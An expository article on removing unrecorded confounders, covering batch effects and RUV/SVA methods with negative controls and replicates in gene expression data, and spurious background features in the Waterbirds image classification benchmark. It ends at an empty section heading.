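# Removing a model's dependence on a confounder that nobody labeled

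## The problem of an unrecorded confounder

A confounder is a factor associated with both the variable a study is about and the measurements it takes, so people can mistake the factor's effect for the effect of interest. The day a laboratory ran its samples can be a confounder, and so can the background of a photograph. If somebody recorded the confounder, removing its influence is usually routine statistics. Often there is no record, because nobody suspected the factor or because the record was lost. Researchers in genomics and machine learning have developed methods for this harder case. Genomics researchers, who measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, estimate the hidden factor from those measurements. Machine learning researchers try to train models that don't rely on the unwanted factor, even though no one has marked which training examples carry it.

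### A false effect from a batch

Suppose a laboratory measures one gene in 100 samples, half of them treated with a drug that has no effect on the gene. The laboratory processes the samples in two batches, A and B, and something about the handling of batch B, perhaps a new bottle of reagent, adds 1 unit to every reading. Biologists call variation caused by when, where or how samples were processed a batch effect. Because batch B contains 80% of the treated samples but only 20% of the untreated ones, the extra unit raises the treated average by 0.8 and the untreated average by 0.2, and the gene appears to respond to the drug by 0.6 units. If both batches had held the same mix of treated and untreated samples, the batch effect would have raised both averages equally and done little harm.

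When the batch is recorded, its effect is easy to correct for. Every reading in batch B includes the extra unit, so treated and untreated samples there differ only by noise, as they do in batch A. A regression with treatment and batch as explanatory variables makes these within-batch comparisons and pools them. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015) write in *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor...* that when both factors are observed, the problem "essentially boils down to a linear regression".

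Even then, the layout of the samples limits the correction. Each batch in the example compares 40 samples with 10, which is less efficient than comparing 25 with 25, so the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from 64 evenly spread samples. In the extreme case, no batch contains both groups. Jacob and colleagues imagine a laboratory that runs all its treated samples on Day 1 and all its untreated samples on Day 2. Removing the difference between the days also removes the difference between treated and untreated samples. This loss of wanted signal along with the unwanted variation is called overcorrection.

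Without the batch record, a comparison of treated with untreated samples cannot distinguish this situation from one in which the drug has a real effect of 0.6 and there is no batch effect. Both would produce the same two averages, 0.6 units apart.

Outsiders can sometimes recover a confounder that nobody recorded. The Mouse ENCODE Consortium, which catalogs the working parts of the mouse genome, had reported that gene activity in human and mouse tissues grouped more by species than by tissue, so that a mouse liver resembled a mouse lung more than it resembled a human liver. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, used the machine and run identifiers in the raw sequence files to show that the 26 samples had been sequenced in five batches, only one of which contained both species. After they corrected for batch, the samples grouped mainly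 by tissue. They did not conclude that tissue mattered more than species, because batch and species overlapped so closely that the correction had also removed most of the species effect. They called the Consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong", since the study design could not settle the question.

### The linear model

Most of the genomic methods rest on one equation, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, use to bring several of them into a common framework:

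Y = Xβ + ZΓ + E

Y is the table of measurements, with a row for each of n samples and a column for each of p genes. X is the variable of interest, such as treatment, and β lists its true effect on each gene. Z holds the hidden factors, that is, the sources of variation that affected the samples but that nobody recorded. Γ holds the loadings, which express how strongly each hidden factor moves each gene. E is random noise. (Strictly, β and Γ carry transposes here, so that the shapes of the matrices match.)

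Nothing in this equation makes Z a confounder. A hidden factor with no relation to treatment only makes the data noisier. The trouble comes from a second equation,

Z = Xα + W

in which α measures how far the hidden factor goes along with the variable of interest, and W is the part of Z that has nothing to do with X. Putting the second equation into the first shows what an analyst finds who regresses the measurements on X alone and ignores Z. The estimate for each gene centers on

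β + Γα

which is the true effect plus a false one. In the batch example, let Z be 1 for batch B and 0 for batch A. Moving from untreated to treated samples raises the share in batch B from 0.2 to 0.8, so α is 0.6. The gene's loading Γ is 1 and its true effect β is 0, and the analyst finds 0 + 1 × 0.6. A gene that batch B pushed up by 2 units would show a false effect of 1.2, and a gene that batch B left alone would show none.

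The same α produces the false effects on all p genes, in proportion to their loadings. A single gene cannot reveal the confounder, but thousands of genes together show a pattern. Wang and colleagues show this pattern in three real datasets, one on a chronic lung disease and two comparing men with women. For each gene they computed a t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If most genes do not respond, these values should form a bell curve around 0 with a spread of about 1. The observed curves were lopsided, off-center, too wide or too narrow, and a formal test of whether α is zero indicated hidden confounders in all three datasets.

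Under the model, even when Z is known, adjusting for it makes the estimated effect less precise, and the loss is larger when confounding is stronger. Wang and colleagues scale X and W to have variance 1, and adjustment then multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 + ‖α‖², where ‖α‖² is the sum of the squared entries of α. On that scale, α in the batch example is 0.75 and the factor is about 1.56, which is why 100 samples give only as much precision as 64 would without confounding.

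If Z is unknown, β is not identifiable in this model, meaning that the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, does not fix its value uniquely. For any other value of α, adjusting β by the loadings times the difference leaves the sum β + Γα unchanged, so the new pair fits the data exactly as well as the old one. More samples do not help. The analyst has to use some outside knowledge, which in genomics often comes from a negative control: a measurement known in advance not to respond to the variable of interest. For a gene that serves as a negative control, β is zero, so any systematic association with treatment has to be Γα. The RUV ("remove unwanted variation") methods build on this. *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data* explains that they were intended for studies in which information about the batches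 is missing.

The original papers use other terms and symbols. Wang and colleagues list "surrogate variables", "latent factors", "latent effects" and "unwanted variation" among the names for what they believe is one phenomenon. Jacob and colleagues write W for the hidden factors and α for the loadings, as do Jiang, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2023) in *Building A Theoretical Foundation for Combining Negative Controls and Replicates*, so their Wα is the ZΓ above.

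Outside the linear model, there is less agreement even on what the problem is. Harrar and Shaham (2026) write in *Revisiting batch effect correction* that the problem "remains ill-defined" despite the many algorithms available, and they list among the open questions which assumptions would make the biological signal identifiable. Their own formulation assumes that the batch labels are known and that a sample's biological state is independent of its batch. A laboratory that lost its records violates the first assumption, and the 80/20 laboratory violates the second.

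### Landbirds and waterbirds

Machine learning meets the same difficulty from the other side. Its standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image collection that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assembled on purpose to contain a misleading correlation. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives their sizes in the training set:

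| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird's shape is a core feature, a part of the input that the model is meant to use. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but that the model is not meant to use. A rule based only on the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, but would misclassify every image in the two small groups.

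Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a model to minimize its average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. The 56 images of waterbirds on land have very little effect on this average. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained this way reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but only 60.0% on its worst group. The network had classified every training image correctly, including those 56, but it failed to generalize. It had fitted the rare images without learning from them what a waterbird looks like in a forest.

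The 60.0% is worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. Researchers report it because average accuracy can hide a complete reliance on the background. To compute it, they need group labels for at least the test images, which record each image's combination of class and spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues also had to balance the backgrounds in their test set, because a 5% share would have left too few examples of the rare combinations for a stable estimate. Researchers still use both the dataset and the measure, for example in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on mitigating spurious correlations.

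Sagawa and colleagues applied group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) to these images. This method uses the group label of every training example to minimize the average loss of the group where that loss is currently highest. It reliably outperformed standard training only when they regularized the network so strongly that it could no longer fit every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, treat group DRO's performance as an upper bound on what to expect from methods that train without group labels.

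The linear model's letters carry over, if loosely. Bird type plays the part of X, the pixels are the measurements Y, and the background is Z. The share of water backgrounds rises from 5% among landbirds to 95% among waterbirds, which makes α 0.9, a more severe case of confounding than the laboratory's 0.6. The direction of the analysis is reversed, however. A biologist asks how Y depends on X, while a classifier has to work out X from Y. (Machine-learning papers usually write x for the input and y for the label, which swaps the letters.)

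The data alone don't determine which features are spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with the same example: if the task were to classify the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction, even though the images were identical. A training set of images and class labels does not specify which of the two tasks is intended. The biologist who cannot split β + Γα faces much the same problem, and solving either one requires something besides the data.

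### Two aims

The two fields correct for confounders with different goals. In genomics the usual goal is an unbiased estimate of β, which shows which genes respond to the disease or the drug. Sometimes the goal is a cleaned table of measurements, Y with ZΓ subtracted, which other people can use for questions that nobody has yet posed. Jacob and colleagues have this second goal in mind when they discuss searching for unknown subtypes of a cancer, where X itself is unobserved. A cleaned table requires the value of the hidden factor in every sample, whereas an unbiased β requires only the total false effect Γα on each gene.

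In machine learning, the aim is usually to get a predictor to stop using the lake, not to measure how much the lake changes the pixels. This doesn't require an estimate of Z, and giving more weight to the right 240 images may be enough. The harm is also different. A false effect of 0.6 is wrong even for the data that produced it, whereas a classifier that relies on the background is accurate while birds appear against their usual backgrounds and fails when they don't.

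A machine-learning researcher can check the result more easily than a biologist, by photographing a duck in a forest or pasting one into a picture of a forest. The biologist doesn't have the true effects to compare with the estimates, so must look for genes whose response is known from other evidence.

### Check plots and uniformity trials

The practice of measuring an unwanted factor with something that cannot respond to the treatment is older than genomics. It comes from agronomy, where the hidden factor was the soil. A plant breeder who sows twenty varieties on twenty plots cannot tell a good variety from a good patch of ground. According to Jiang and colleagues, breeders in the late 1800s began to scatter plots of a single "check" variety among the others and to adjust each test variety's yield using the yields of nearby check plots. Since every check plot carries the same variety, differences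 between them reflect the ground and its conditions, as a negative control should.

The adjustment took several forms. Eden, in *The Development of Field Experiments in Agricultural Research*, describes how Holtsmark and Larsen proposed in 1905 to put a check on every third plot and compare each test plot with the three nearest checks. Others used only the two checks on either side and assumed that fertility changed evenly between them, so they could calculate what the check variety would have yielded on each plot in between. Kristensen, in *Anlæg og Opgørelse af Markforsøg*, a Danish paper on the layout of field trials, objected that the check plots took up a large part of the land and left less room for repeating the varieties under test. Eden's main complaint was that the experimenter had no measure of the error in the correction itself. The practice nearly died out after 1936, when the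 statistician Frank Yates showed the advantages of randomized and incomplete block designs. In the linear model, randomization breaks the link between the soil and the treatment, so α is zero apart from chance and no one has to estimate Z. Check plots survived in large trials where breeders could not repeat every variety.

A uniformity trial does the same job in time instead of space. The experimenter treats a whole field alike for a season, harvests it plot by plot, and keeps the yields as a map of its fertility. Sanders (1930), in *A note on the value of uniformity trials for subsequent experiments*, worked out how to use this map to adjust later yields. Subtracting a plot's earlier yield from its later one can increase the variance, because it adds the first year's noise to the second's. If the two years are equally variable, subtraction reduces the variance only when their correlation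 exceeds 0.5. Regression subtracts only the part of the later yield that the earlier one predicts, and it reduces the variance of the later yields by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the years.

Sanders tried this on records from two Danish fields, treating the last year of each as if it were the experiment. On the first field, using yields from three earlier seasons cut the error variance from 42.0 to 17.2, making the experiment almost two and a half times as precise. On the second, once a sensible layout had accounted for the field's old ridges and furrows, the plots' relative yields were not consistent from year to year. Earlier yields therefore did not help, and using two or three seasons of them made the estimates slightly worse. The method was sound on both fields, but it improves precision only when the soil affects the control and experimental seasons in the same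 way, as it did only on the first. Jiang and colleagues find the same rationale in Lucas and colleagues (2006), who, more than seventy years later, corrected gene measurements by regressing them on the main patterns of variation among control probes.

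## How genomics estimates a hidden factor from controls and replicates

If the laboratory in the drug example has no batch record, the analyst can try to reconstruct the missing batch column of the regression from the measurements. A batch that shifts thousands of genes leaves the same pattern across the samples in each gene, with varying strength, and matrix algebra can extract that shared pattern. The treatment also leaves a shared pattern, which resembles the batch's when the two are confounded. The methods below differ mainly in how they keep the treatment out of the estimate of the batch.

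### Removing the largest principal components

The first principal component of an expression table is the pattern across samples that accounts for as much of the variation in all the genes as any single pattern can. The second accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. A standard computation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), finds all of them at once. The simplest correction uses them directly:

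1. Subtract each gene's average and compute the principal components of the table.
2. Keep the k largest components.
3. Regress every gene on X and these k components, and take the coefficient on X as the gene's effect.

Geneticists widely use this approach in genome-wide association studies, which look for DNA variants associated with a trait (Gerard and Stephens, 2017, *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*). The main hidden factor in these studies is ancestry, which is associated with variation across the whole genome, far more strongly than the trait is. In expression data, however, a disease or a drug may be one of the largest sources of variation. The leading components then contain some of the signal of interest, and controlling for them removes it. Jacob and colleagues say the approach relies on a prior belief that every unwanted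 factor explains more variance than any factor of interest.

An obvious repair is to regress X out of every gene first and take the components from the residuals, where the treatment can no longer appear. The batch example shows why this fails. Take a gene whose reading, apart from noise, is simply 1 in batch B and 0 in batch A. Batch B holds 20% of the untreated samples and 80% of the treated ones, so

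reading = 0.2 + 0.6X + W

where W is what remains of the batch once the two group averages are gone. The residuals lead the analyst to W. But W is uncorrelated with X by construction, so adding it to the regression leaves the coefficient on X at exactly 0.6. All it does is reduce the leftover noise, which makes the false effect look more certain.

In *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, Leek and Storey (2007) tried this repair on simulated data, along with another that discards only the component most correlated with X. Both sometimes produced more bias than no adjustment.

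### Surrogate variable analysis

Leek and Storey's own method, surrogate variable analysis (SVA), uses the residuals only to find out which genes the hidden factor affects. It then goes back to the original measurements of those genes to estimate the factor:

1. Regress X out of every gene and compute the principal components of the residuals. Keep the components that account for more variation than chance would produce.
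2. For each component kept, test every gene for association with it and select the genes that appear to be associated.
3. Compute the principal components of the original measurements of the selected genes, and take the one that correlates best with the residual component. This is a surrogate variable.
4. Regress every gene on X and all the surrogate variables, with separate coefficients for each gene.

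Step 3 avoids the problem with residuals by using the original measurements, which still contain all of Z, including the part correlated with the treatment. A surrogate variable can therefore correlate with X. In the batch example, it should closely match the lost batch column, and the regression in step 4 would then put the drug's effect near zero. The selection in step 2 matters because the original measurements also contain the treatment's effects, which might dominate across all genes. The hidden factor should dominate among genes chosen for their link to it.

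To decide how many components to keep, Leek and Storey shuffle each gene's residuals across the samples, separately for each gene. This removes any pattern the genes share but preserves each gene's variance. They then regress X out again, compute the components of the shuffled table and record the share of variance each component explains. They repeat this many times. The p-value of each real component is the fraction of shuffled tables in which the component of the same rank explained at least as large a share.

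The surrogate variables need not match individual hidden factors. If batch and patient age both affect the data, any two variables whose weighted sums can reproduce batch and age will work, because regressing on them removes the same variation as regressing on batch and age themselves. Every method in this section can therefore give the analyst a usable correction without revealing what the hidden factors were.

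SVA requires no record of the batches and no list of control genes, but it has drawbacks. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* (2020) lists two: the analyst has to recompute the surrogate variables for each new dataset, and the correction can remove important but unknown biological differences. An unsuspected subtype of a disease produces a shared pattern just as a batch does, and the four steps treat both alike. Step 3 can also go wrong when the hidden factor affects largely the same genes as the treatment, because the leading pattern among those genes may then mix the two effects. Jacob and colleagues expect SVA to do well as long as the unwanted factors are not too correlated with the factor of interest.

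Researchers still use the method. *Gene expression meta-analysis in the prefrontal cortex* (2026), a study of suicidal risk, applied it alongside recorded variables such as sex, age and tissue acidity, so the surrogate variables only had to account for variation that the recorded variables did not explain.

### RUV-2

In SVA an algorithm picks the genes that reveal the hidden factor. Johann Gagnon-Bartsch and Terence Speed proposed in 2012 that the analyst should name them instead, using prior knowledge of which genes do not respond to X. For these negative controls β is zero, and the linear model shrinks to

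Y_c = ZΓ_c + E_c

where the subscript c marks the columns of the control genes. All the systematic variation in these columns is unwanted. However strongly the treatment affects other genes, it cannot show up here. The resulting method is RUV-2, named for its two steps, which Jacob and colleagues set out as follows:

1. Compute the SVD of the control genes' measurements and keep the k largest components as the estimate of Z.
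2. Regress every gene on X and the estimated Z.

The method does not regress X out of the controls first, so the estimate of Z keeps any correlation the true factor has with X. The same hidden factors must affect the controls and the other genes, but they can affect each gene by a different amount, because step 2 estimates each gene's loadings separately. This assumption is weaker than that of older corrections, which rescale each sample by the average of its controls and so assume that a batch affects every gene about equally.

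Step 2 requires X, which an analyst searching for unknown subtypes of a cancer doesn't have. Naive RUV-2, which avoids X by regressing every gene on the estimated Z alone and subtracting the fit, overcorrects. For example, if the estimate of Z is perfect and a drug raises some gene by 1 unit, but batch B is 80% treated and batch A only 20%, the drug raises batch B's average by 0.6 more than batch A's. The estimated batch effect then includes that 0.6. Subtracting it takes 0.48 off the treated average and 0.12 off the untreated one, so the drug's apparent effect drops from 1 to 0.64.

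In general, naive RUV-2 removes a share r² of the effect, where r is the correlation between X and Z. Jacob and colleagues penalize large loadings so that the correction removes less in directions where the control genes varied little.

Even when X is known, RUV-2 depends heavily on the controls because it estimates Z from them alone. A small set of controls gives a noisy estimate. If a control responds to the treatment, the estimated Z includes some of that response, and step 2 then adjusts every gene for a column that partly reflects the treatment.

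### RUV-4

RUV-4, which Gagnon-Bartsch, Jacob and Speed described in 2013, relies less on the controls. Regressing out X, as in the failed repair above, turns Z into W, which can't replace the batch column, but it doesn't change the loadings. The residuals follow WΓ plus noise, with the same Γ as before, so all the genes, controls or not, can help to estimate the loadings. Only α, a single number for each hidden factor, has to be estimated from the controls.

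1. Regress every gene on X. Keep the coefficients, which are the observed effects and estimate β + Γα.
2. Run a factor analysis, such as an SVD, on the residuals of all the genes to estimate the loadings Γ.
3. Among the control genes, where β is zero, regress the observed effects on the loadings. The slope estimates α.
4. Subtract Γα from the observed effect of every gene.

The regression in step 3 runs across genes, not across samples as in step 1. Gerard and Stephens explain that the original RUV-4 uses ordinary least squares in step 3, while the version by Wang and colleagues gives noisier control genes less weight. A related method by Sun and colleagues (2012) needs no list of controls. According to Jacob and colleagues, it also estimates the loadings first, but then penalizes β to favor solutions in which few genes respond to X.

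### Three genes by hand

Suppose we estimate from the residuals that a single hidden factor has loadings of 1, 2 and 1.5 on three genes. Their observed effects are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.75. Genes 1 and 2 are controls, and we want to know how much of gene 3's observed effect is real.

The least-squares slope for the controls is the sum of loading times observed effect, divided by the sum of squared loadings:

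α = (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.0) / (1² + 2²) = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5

The regression has no intercept, because a gene that neither the treatment nor the hidden factor affects should show no effect at all. With α at 0.5, the false effect on gene 3 is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which leaves a true effect of 1.0. (The scale of the loadings is arbitrary. Doubling all three would halve α and leave the answer the same.)

Now suppose that gene 2 is a bad control and really does respond to the treatment, with a true effect of 0.4. Its observed effect becomes 1.4. The loadings stay as they were, since they come from residuals, but the slope changes:

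α = (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.4) / 5 = 3.3 / 5 = 0.66

| Gene | Observed effect | Estimated false effect | Corrected effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good control) | 0.50 | 0.66 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 2 (bad control) | 1.40 | 1.32 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.0 |

Gene 3 has lost almost a quarter of its true effect. The corrected values of the controls don't show which one is bad, because the bad control ends up close to zero, as a control should, while the good one appears to respond. Any gene that does not respond gets a false effect in the opposite direction, which would be −0.48 for a gene with a loading of 3.

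The error in α is 0.16, which is the bad control's true effect times its loading, divided by the sum of squared loadings over all controls (0.4 × 2 / 5). A bad control therefore causes a larger error if the hidden factor affects it strongly. Adding good controls reduces the error. Eight more with loadings of 1 would raise the denominator from 5 to 13, reduce the error to about 0.06 and bring gene 3's estimate back up to 0.91. Bad controls with true effects in opposite directions can also offset one another. Adding controls doesn't help, however, if the treatment shifts them in the same direction as gene 2 and in proportion to their loadings.

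### Filling in a missing block

RUV-2 and RUV-4 look like different procedures, but Gerard and Stephens show that both solve the same puzzle. Following Wang and colleagues, they replace the samples with weighted combinations of samples. With a single treatment variable, and leaving aside the overall average, one combination carries all the information about the difference between treated and untreated samples. In the others the treatment cancels out. Sorting the genes into controls and the rest then divides the table into four blocks:

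| | Control genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Combination that carries the treatment | Unwanted variation | Unwanted variation + treatment effect |
| Combinations free of the treatment | Unwanted variation | Unwanted variation |

Three of the blocks contain only unwanted variation and noise. The top right block also contains the effect of the treatment. An analyst who could fill in the values that block would have had without the treatment could subtract them from the observed values to get β. This is a case of matrix imputation, the task of filling in a table's missing entries.

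RUV-2 first estimates the hidden factor from the controls in the left-hand column, then uses the bottom row to find the other genes' loadings. RUV-4 first estimates every gene's loadings from the bottom row, then uses the top left block to find the hidden factor's value in the combination that carries the treatment. In the three-gene example, the top row is 0.5, 1.0 and a blank, and the loadings from the bottom row are 1, 2 and 1.5. The hidden factor's value is therefore 0.5, so the blank has to be 0.75.

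This view lets the analyst choose any imputation algorithm. Gerard and Stephens used Bayesian factor analysis to build a version called RUVB, partly to account for uncertainty in the estimated hidden factor. Most other methods treat that estimate as exact.

### Replicates: RUVs and RUV-III

RUV-2 and RUV-4 estimate β for a treatment that the analyst already knows. They are poorly suited to the other goal in genomics, which is to produce a cleaned table. In the manual for his RUV software, *Detect and Remove Unwanted Variation using Negative Controls*, Gagnon-Bartsch (2019) explains how to extract an adjusted table from either method but advises against analyzing it further. The adjustment can overfit, severely when k is large, and later analyses of the table can give artificially good results. For a table that others will analyze, he recommends a method that uses replicates.

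A replicate is a repeated measurement of the same sample. The sample's biology is the same both times, so subtracting one measurement from the other cancels it. Jacob and colleagues treat these differences as artificial control samples. The biology being studied has no effect on a control gene (β is zero), and it doesn't differ between replicates (X is zero for their difference). The analyst can use control genes to estimate the hidden factor's value in each sample (Z) and replicates to estimate how strongly it affects each gene (Γ).

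Sequencing machines report gene activity as counts, and Risso and Dudoit (2014), in *Remove Unwanted Variation from RNA-Seq Data*, provide three versions of RUV for such data. RUVg is RUV-2 adapted to counts, with the factor analysis done on the logarithms of the control genes' counts. RUVr takes its factors from the residuals of a first regression on X, so it cannot correct for the part of a hidden factor that goes along with the treatment, for the reason worked out above. RUVs uses replicates:

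1. Take logarithms of the counts. Within each set of replicates, subtract the set's average from every member, gene by gene.
2. Compute the SVD of these deviations and keep the loadings of the k largest components.
3. In every sample, including those without replicates, regress the control genes' values on their loadings. The slopes estimate Z for that sample.
4. Regress each gene's counts on X and the estimated Z.

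The analyst still has to name control genes for step 3, but can choose them less strictly than with RUVg because the loadings come from differences that contain no treatment effect. Step 4 uses X again, so the method can't be used when X is unknown.

RUV-III, which Molania and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts in the same way and ends differently. In Jiang and colleagues' account, the steps are:

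1. Take the deviations of replicate measurements from their averages, combine them across all sets of replicates, and use the k strongest patterns among them to estimate the loadings Γ.
2. Subtract each control gene's average, then regress the controls on their loadings to estimate Z for every sample.
3. Multiply the estimated Z by the estimated Γ and subtract the product from the table.

RUV-III keeps the loadings it estimated from the replicates, since the treatment did not affect that estimate. Refitting them without X would repeat the problem with naive RUV-2, where the regression counted some of the drug's effect as a batch effect.

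Suppose a technician measures one sample in both batches, and the readings for the three genes differ by 1, 2 and 1.5. These differences are the loadings. Another sample, measured only once, has readings 0.5, 1.0 and 1.75 above the genes' averages. For the two controls, genes 1 and 2, dividing the amount above average by the loading gives a hidden factor of 0.5. The correction therefore subtracts 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 from gene 3, leaving it 1.0 above average. The technician doesn't need to know whether the sample was treated or what the study was about.

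Replicates can reveal unwanted variation only from sources that affect them differently. If a technician splits a tube just before sequencing, both halves come from tissue that sat at room temperature for the same time before freezing, so comparing them cannot reveal the effect of that delay. Jiang and colleagues therefore note that replicates capture more unwanted variation when a laboratory creates them earlier in the process. Jacob and colleagues add that replicates are often available for technical sources of variation but rarely for biological ones.

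### Pseudo-replicates of pseudo-samples

Many large studies have no usable replicates, including The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of expression data on about 11,000 tissue samples from 33 types of cancer. Molania, Foroutan and colleagues (2022), in *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS*, also wanted to remove the effect of tumor purity, the proportion of cancer cells in a piece of tumor. Replicates could not have helped with that, because repeated measurements of one tumor sample have essentially the same purity.

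Their solution was to construct replicates out of averages, which they call pseudo-replicates of pseudo-samples (PRPS):

1. Identify the sources of unwanted variation, and divide the samples into groups that are biologically similar.
2. Find small sets of samples that belong to the same biological group and are also alike in the unwanted factor, for example because they were on the same laboratory plate. Average the expression of each set to make a pseudo-sample.
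3. Treat the pseudo-samples from one biological group as replicates of each other.
4. Run RUV-III.

For colon cancer, Molania and colleagues combined four molecular subtypes with three levels of a form of genetic instability to define 12 biological groups. When a group had at least three samples on each of two or more plates, they averaged those samples separately for each plate. If a group's averages differ between two plates, most of the difference should be due to the plates.

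For tumor purity in breast cancer, they took each of five subtypes, averaged its three purest tumors and its three least pure tumors separately, and treated the two averages as replicates. They built separate sets of replicates for library size (the total number of sequence reads in a sample) and for the plates and chemistry of the sequencing runs.

PRPS extends RUV-III to factors that no real replicate could capture, but with a weaker guarantee that the replicates share the same biology. Unlike two halves of one tube, two trios of tumors are matched only on the biology used to group them. If, for example, the purest tumors of a subtype also tend to be the most aggressive, the difference between the two trios' averages includes aggressiveness, and RUV-III can remove it along with purity.

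The method also requires more knowledge than the others. The analyst must have some idea of what the unwanted factors are and a way to rank or sort the samples by them, but doesn't always need a record of them. When Molania and colleagues combined the TCGA breast tumors with two cohorts from another research group, they inferred the batches in those cohorts from the data. For each sample, they computed how far its genes typically lay above or below their medians across all samples, which should be near zero in clean data. The values formed three clusters in each cohort, and they treated each cluster as a batch.

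Grouping tumors by biology is somewhat circular, because researchers assign subtypes using the same expression data they want to correct. Molania and colleagues assigned subtypes under two standard but imperfect normalizations, and built pseudo-samples only from tumors that received the same subtype both times. They report that a rough grouping was good enough, and that RUV-III still performed reasonably well after they scrambled some subtype labels.

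A group of samples can't help estimate a hidden factor that doesn't vary within it. Healthy tissue from next to a breast tumor is more uniform than the tumor itself and would otherwise make good pseudo-samples. But the laboratories had processed all 94 of these samples with the same sequencing chemistry, so they contained no information about how the two chemistries differed.

### Choosing the control genes

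All these procedures need control genes, except SVA and the methods that work only from principal components or residuals. Analysts get these genes from three places.

Spike-ins are synthetic RNA molecules that a technician adds to each sample in known amounts. Gerard and Stephens list them as controls that analysts use to adjust for technical factors such as the batch. Spike-ins cannot respond to a disease or a drug, because they were never in the patient. For the same reason, they cannot reveal the effects of anything that happened before the technician added them, such as how someone collected or stored the tissue. One common set contains only 92 different molecules, not all of which reach a detectable level, and a factor analysis of several dozen noisy columns gives an imprecise estimate. The laboratory process may also affect spike-ins through different factors from those that affect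 the sample's own RNA.

Housekeeping genes maintain basic functions that every cell needs, so biologists expect their activity to be stable. Like the other genes, they are in the sample from the start, so they can reveal biological factors, such as a patient's ancestry, as well as technical ones. But their stability is an assumption, and a drug that alters a cell's metabolism may well change their activity too.

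The third option is to pick controls from the data. The analyst first tests every gene for a response to X without any correction, then uses the least responsive genes as "empirical" controls. This easily yields thousands of controls, but the reasoning is circular because the confounding that the controls are meant to remove also distorts the first test. With α still at 0.5, consider a gene with a loading of 1 and a true effect of −0.5. Its false effect is +0.5, so it shows no response and becomes a control. Gene 2, again a valid control with a loading of 2, shows an effect of 1.0 and is rejected. If the analyst used only the accepted gene, the estimate of α would be zero and gene 3's effect would stay at its uncorrected 1.75. Genes that the hidden factor barely affects also pass the test, and these do no harm but add almost nothing to the estimate. Picking controls from the data works best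 when confounding is mild and correction matters least.

Molania and colleagues reduce the circularity by looking for genes that vary with the unwanted factors as well as genes that do not vary with the biology. For colon cancer, they kept genes that differed little between subtypes, correlated weakly with tumor purity, and correlated strongly (above 0.9) with the average of a set of housekeeping genes. This left 262 genes. For breast cancer, they tested for differences between subtypes separately within each sequencing chemistry, so that differences between chemistries could not be mistaken for differences between subtypes.

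They accept any set of genes that helps RUV-III remove unwanted variation, as judged by several measures of quality, and write that "whether or not they are ideal negative control genes is not our concern". This is workable for cancers with well-known subtypes, because researchers can check that the subtypes survive the correction. It gives less protection to biological differences that nobody has thought to check.

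A control can have a nonzero effect if the analyst knows its size. Risso and Dudoit's manual describes how to use genes with known, nonzero responses by subtracting the response first. In the example with the bad control, an analyst who knew that gene 2 responded by 0.4 could subtract this from its observed 1.4 and recover the right α. This is possible in practice because manufacturers sell pairs of spike-in mixtures that contain the same molecules in different, known proportions.

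### Choosing the number of factors

All of these methods also need a value for k, the number of hidden factors. If k is too small, some unwanted variation stays in the data. If k is too large, the extra factors use up information needed to estimate β, and when the controls are imperfect, they also create more ways for the treatment to affect the correction. Small studies can support only a few hidden factors. With three treated and three untreated samples, the two group averages use two of the six degrees of freedom, and each hidden factor uses another.

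SVA estimates the number of hidden factors, k, by shuffling the residuals. For RUV-4, Gagnon-Bartsch's software includes a function that suggests a value of k, using a cutoff based on the largest component expected in a table of pure noise. The manual warns that this value will not always be the best choice and will often be a poor one for RUV-2. RUVg also has a setting that discards the largest component of the control genes in case it "captures the effect of interest". An analyst needs this setting only if the controls respond to the treatment, and discarding one component may not remove all of that response.

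Many analysts try several values of k and compare the results, often by checking the histogram of p-values from testing all the genes. Leek and Storey explain that the p-values of genes that do not respond should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the histogram should be flat apart from a peak near zero for the genes that do respond. If the histogram slopes or sags, k may be too small or the controls may be poor.

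The check is inconclusive, though, because Leek and Storey show that a hidden factor can produce a peak of p-values near zero, just as real effects do. An analyst who increases k until the peak disappears may have removed either a false signal or a real one.

RUV-III's developers give different advice on how many factors, k, to estimate. Since the treatment cannot enter the replicate differences, extra factors should be less dangerous than in RUV-2. The largest possible k is the number of measurements minus the number of distinct samples, so a study that makes 100 measurements on 80 samples can estimate at most 20 factors. Based on a theorem about very large datasets, Jiang and colleagues recommend a generous k, up to this maximum where the computation is feasible, and the software uses the maximum by default. Molania and colleagues tried a range of values on data from real tumors and judged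 each result by statistical measures and known biology. They found that RUV-III usually still works when k is too large, "but not always".

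## How machine learning infers hidden groups from a model's errors and representations

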